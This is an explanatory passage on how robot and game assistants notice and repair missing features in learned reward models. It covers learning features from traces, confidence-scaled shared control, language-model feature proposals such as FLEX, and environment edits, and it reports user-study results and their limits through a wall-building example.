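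They then tested whether other people could teach features. Twelve participants, all with technical backgrounds, used a cursor to drag a simulated arm because the COVID-19 pandemic ruled out work with the real one. After practising on one feature, each participant gave ten traces for each of three others: distance from the table, distance from the laptop, and personal space around a human. The learned features were far more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and not significantly less accurate than features taught by experts (p = 0.0964). Rewards built on the participants' features also outperformed rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

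The study tested only step 2 with ordinary users. The researchers told participants which feature to teach, and experts supplied the corrections that set the weights. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues note that they still need to test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as someone who has just pushed the arm away might. A longer version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), adds a setting without detection, in which the person teaches every feature first and then the reward that combines them.

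### Handing back control and learning a new task

Zurek and colleagues' robot shares control with the person, so it can reduce its help gradually while a goal is missing. At each moment it carries out

α · (person's command) + (1 − α) · (robot's best action), with α = min(1, 1/β̂)

where β̂ is its confidence in the most likely known goal. At β̂ = 10 the person supplies 10% of the movement, at β̂ = 2 half, and at β̂ = 1 or below all of it. A building assistant could similarly do a share 1 − α of its usual work. For the user whose twenty actions gave "low" a β of about 0.47 and "tall" a β of 0, it would place no blocks at all.

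When the robot flags a missing goal, it asks for demonstrations of the new task. It learns a cost function from them and adds it to its list, so it can recognise the task and help next time.

Zurek and colleagues tested this with 11 people, most of them with a technical background, who steered a simulated robot arm with a keyboard. One task had a goal that was already in the robot's model, one had a goal that was missing from it, and one required pouring from a cup, a skill the model also lacked. For each of the last two tasks, participants gave five demonstrations and then tried the task again.

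| Situation | Result with confidence-based help |
|---|---|
| Known goal | Less effort and error than with no help, and about as good as a standard assistant |
| Unknown task, before learning | Less effort and error than with the standard assistant, and about the same as no help |
| Unknown goal, after learning | Less effort than with no help, but no improvement in error |
| Pouring, after learning | Less effort and smoother movement than with no help |

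The standard assistant sometimes pulled people to the wrong goal and kept them from pouring. Before the robot learned from demonstrations, the benefit of the new method was that the robot stayed out of the way. The robot's confidence controlled how much it helped, but the researchers scheduled the demonstrations in advance, so the study doesn't show how often the robot would have asked for them at the right moment. Zurek and colleagues also warn that a very clumsy user pursuing a known goal might seem to be doing something new. The robot would then ask for demonstrations of a task it already knows.

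Their robot learns a whole task, whereas feature expansive reward learning adds a single consideration that can apply to many tasks. If the wall-builder demonstrated a wall with four gaps, the assistant might add "wall with gaps here" to its goals and leave the same gaps when the user was working on the other side of the house.

### Letting a language model name the feature

A user can say "I can't see" faster than they can give ten traces, and a language model can turn the remark into a feature. It may also be able to guess the feature from behaviour. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a person's demonstration and the path the robot would have taken under its current reward. The model named one feature that explained the difference and wrote code to calculate it. The robot then refitted its weights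 and compared its new path with the demonstration. If the two still differed too much, it queried the model for another feature.

This method finds a missing feature without any explanation from the person. However, to test whether anything was still missing in their simulations, Peng and colleagues measured the difference between the two paths using the true features, which a real assistant doesn't have. They suggest having a person judge the new path instead.

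In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the person using the robot reports the problem. When someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system, called FLEX, uses GPT-4o to check whether the existing features already cover the complaint. If they don't, GPT-4o adds distance from the laptop as a feature. It then checks whether to broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and whether to drop irrelevant ones, such as distance from a wooden bowl. FLEX sets the feature weights from demonstrations.

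Twelve participants used each of three methods to correct a simulated robot arm through five stages of a task. They rated FLEX significantly higher than Peng and colleagues' method on task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047). The researchers set the preference in advance and showed the ideal path next to the robot's. Participants therefore only had to describe a difference they could see, whereas someone at home would have to notice the problem without being shown an ideal path.

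A robot can also direct people's attention to neglected features when it asks which of two behaviours they prefer, as in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). Like Merker and colleagues' method, this method finds gaps only among features already on a list, but a language model can write the list.

### Turning "keep my view clear" into a feature

The wall-builder could show the assistant what is missing by standing with a wall in front of their face and then moving until they can see the building site, or they could type "You're blocking my view". Either way, the missing feature φ might be the fraction of sight lines from the player's head to the site that hit a block. If 8 of 20 lines hit one, φ = 0.4. The assistant can learn this feature only if its state records where the player is standing.

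With the feature in place, the reward for each step becomes

R = progress towards the goal − w · φ

Suppose w = 5 and a correct block at eye level would raise φ by 0.4. Placing it now is worth at most 1 − 5 · 0.4 = −1, even if the player walks away after a single step. Once the player moves somewhere with a clear view, placing the same block leaves φ unchanged and is worth +1. The assistant therefore builds the tall wall, but works elsewhere while the player stands behind it.

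The user's actions could also suggest the wrong feature. If the user breaks blocks in front of their face, the wall gets lower as the view clears, and if they walk backwards, their distance from the wall changes too.

| What the user does | Blocked view | Height of the wall | Closeness to the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks blocks at eye level from the top down | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Walks backwards | Falls | Same | Falls |
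| Steps along the wall and past its end | Falls | Same | About the same |
| Swaps a stone block for glass | Falls | Same | Same |

Only the last two actions can separate the view from the alternatives. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested an approach similar to the glass block. The robot repeats the same movement while the person changes the scene, so only the changed object can explain the person's edit. A laptop that the robot should avoid stood next to a cup that it could ignore. When the traces moved the robot, every network they tried learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the traces moved the laptop instead, one of their networks learned a feature close to the right one. The researchers made all the traces themselves and haven't tested whether users would think of editing the scene.

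Ordinary building can also provide the evidence. In an earlier section, a broken block and a sideways step were each worth +1 under "tall with a view" while the wall was in the way. At β = 2, a block broken at eye level favours "low" over "tall with a view" by 1.75 to 1, and a sideways step favours "tall with a view" by about 4 to 1. If the user adds a block to the top row outside their line of sight, that favours "tall with a view" by about 55 to 1, because a person who wanted a low wall would almost never do it. Four gaps at eye level favour "low" by about 9 to 1, and one block added there in the top row changes the odds to about 6 to 1 for "tall with a view".

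### When the new feature is wrong

A new feature can fit the correction that prompted it and still be wrong. In feature expansive reward learning, the robot refits its weights to the same push that triggered the flag, and assigns the whole push to one feature. If the person's traces had taught "distance from the cup" by mistake, that feature would get the weight, and the flag would disappear because the push no longer looked strange. Similarly, "the user likes stepping sideways" would explain four sideways steps as well as the view does. The assistant should therefore test a new feature on behaviour that wasn't used to learn the feature, preferably in a different place.

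Irrelevant details of the state can also mislead the network. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train on both positions and orientations, so they gave each network only one or the other. Someone therefore had to know which one the missing feature depended on.

Some preferences are hard to demonstrate. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues mention comfort, which people may not know how to show as a movement, and hard limits, which don't fade gradually from high to low. A user who wants the house to feel cosy could more easily say so, but the assistant would then depend on a language model's idea of cosiness. The FLEX paper reports that the system handles widely held preferences easily but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. A more capable model would probably write better code and make better guesses, but it can't know an unusual preference that nobody has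 expressed. FLEX also ignores the strength of a complaint, so it uses "stay even further away from the laptop" to learn which features matter but not how much they matter.

The repair process is also limited in what it can express. In their grid tasks, Peng and colleagues prompted a model for a feature that code could compute from the agent's position relative to visible objects. Given the wall-builder's sideways steps, a model with those instructions might well return "distance from the wall".

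How the gap came to light also differed between the tests:

| Method | How the tests identified the gap | What people provided |
|---|---|---|
| Feature expansive reward learning | Researchers told participants what to teach | Ten traces per feature |
| Zurek and colleagues | The robot's confidence limited its help, but researchers scheduled the teaching | Five demonstrations per task |
| Peng and colleagues | Software compared paths using the true features | Demonstrations |
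| FLEX | Participants saw the ideal path next to the robot's | Typed corrections |
| Ngui and colleagues | Researchers knew the missing feature | Traces made by the researchers |

None of these tests followed ordinary users from an omission that nobody had pointed out, through the robot's own flag, to a working repair.

The model may still be incomplete after a correct repair. The user who wanted a view may also want the door kept clear, and may not react until something blocks it. A long period without flags is some evidence that the model is complete. If unexplained behaviour occurred in 5% of situations, the chance of seeing none in 60 independent situations would be about 5%. But this is evidence only about omissions that would raise a flag in situations like those 60. The model could still lack preferences that the user never acts on, or preferences behind behaviour that another reward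 explains.

### Repair or a richer start

The designer could instead give the assistant a much larger reward model from the beginning. The best argument for this is that repair starts only after the user has reacted to something, which is too late if the robot has already spilled coffee on the laptop. If the view is on the list from the start with an unknown weight, the assistant can ask about it or plan for the worst case before it places the first block. Milli and colleagues' simulations also support a long list, since extra features did much less harm than missing ones.

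Language models have made long lists easy to produce. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses one to search for reward functions, written as code, that fit expert behaviour. Such code can express far more than a weighted sum of a few features, and people can read and check it. *Masked IRL* (2025) starts from the full state and has a language model mark the parts that don't matter for an instruction, so that the learned reward ignores them. This helps if the marks are right, but if the model marked the player's position as irrelevant to building a wall, the learned reward would again leave out the view.

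The main argument against starting with a rich list of features is that too many of them can explain the same correction. Suppose the list contains 50 features that the user doesn't care about, and each has a 50% chance of changing in a way that fits any given correction. One correction leaves about 25 of them as possible explanations. Five independent corrections leave one or two, and ten usually leave none. If the user says "I can't see", that one sentence may be enough to identify the right feature.

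Experiments also support adding features one at a time. In Peng and colleagues' simulated coffee task, the researchers moved the laptop after training and scored each robot's path from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). The one-at-a-time method scored 0.93, asking the language model for all the features at once scored 0.54, and learning from the full state scored 0.38. The advantage was smaller for other features and nearly vanished for distance from the person (0.53, 0.50 and 0.44).

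The tests of FLEX in small gridworlds suggest that the better choice depends on what is wrong with the list. The table gives scores on the same scale.

| What the feature list needed | Only adding features | Pruning an exhaustive list | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new feature | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| A broader feature | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Fewer features | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

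Pruning an exhaustive list did almost as well as adding features when one was missing, and better when the list needed all three changes. It did worse than adding when the list needed one feature added and one removed (0.43, compared with 0.59). Researchers can easily write an exhaustive list for a gridworld because they know every object in it, but in a real home someone has to think of each feature or have a language model suggest it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) lets any text in a possibly enormous set serve as a hypothesis about the reward, but it still assumes that the set contains the true one.

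A designer can combine the two approaches by using a long list of features for caution and a short one for learning. The assistant could keep the view, noise and clear doorways on the long list and ask before doing anything that would affect them. It would move a feature to the short list only when the user mentions it or varied behaviour supports it. This would protect the wall-builder's view from the time the first block is laid, without treating every broken block as evidence about fifty features. A longer list can also keep the detector from noticing a missing feature, so the assistant should calculate its confidence from the short list.
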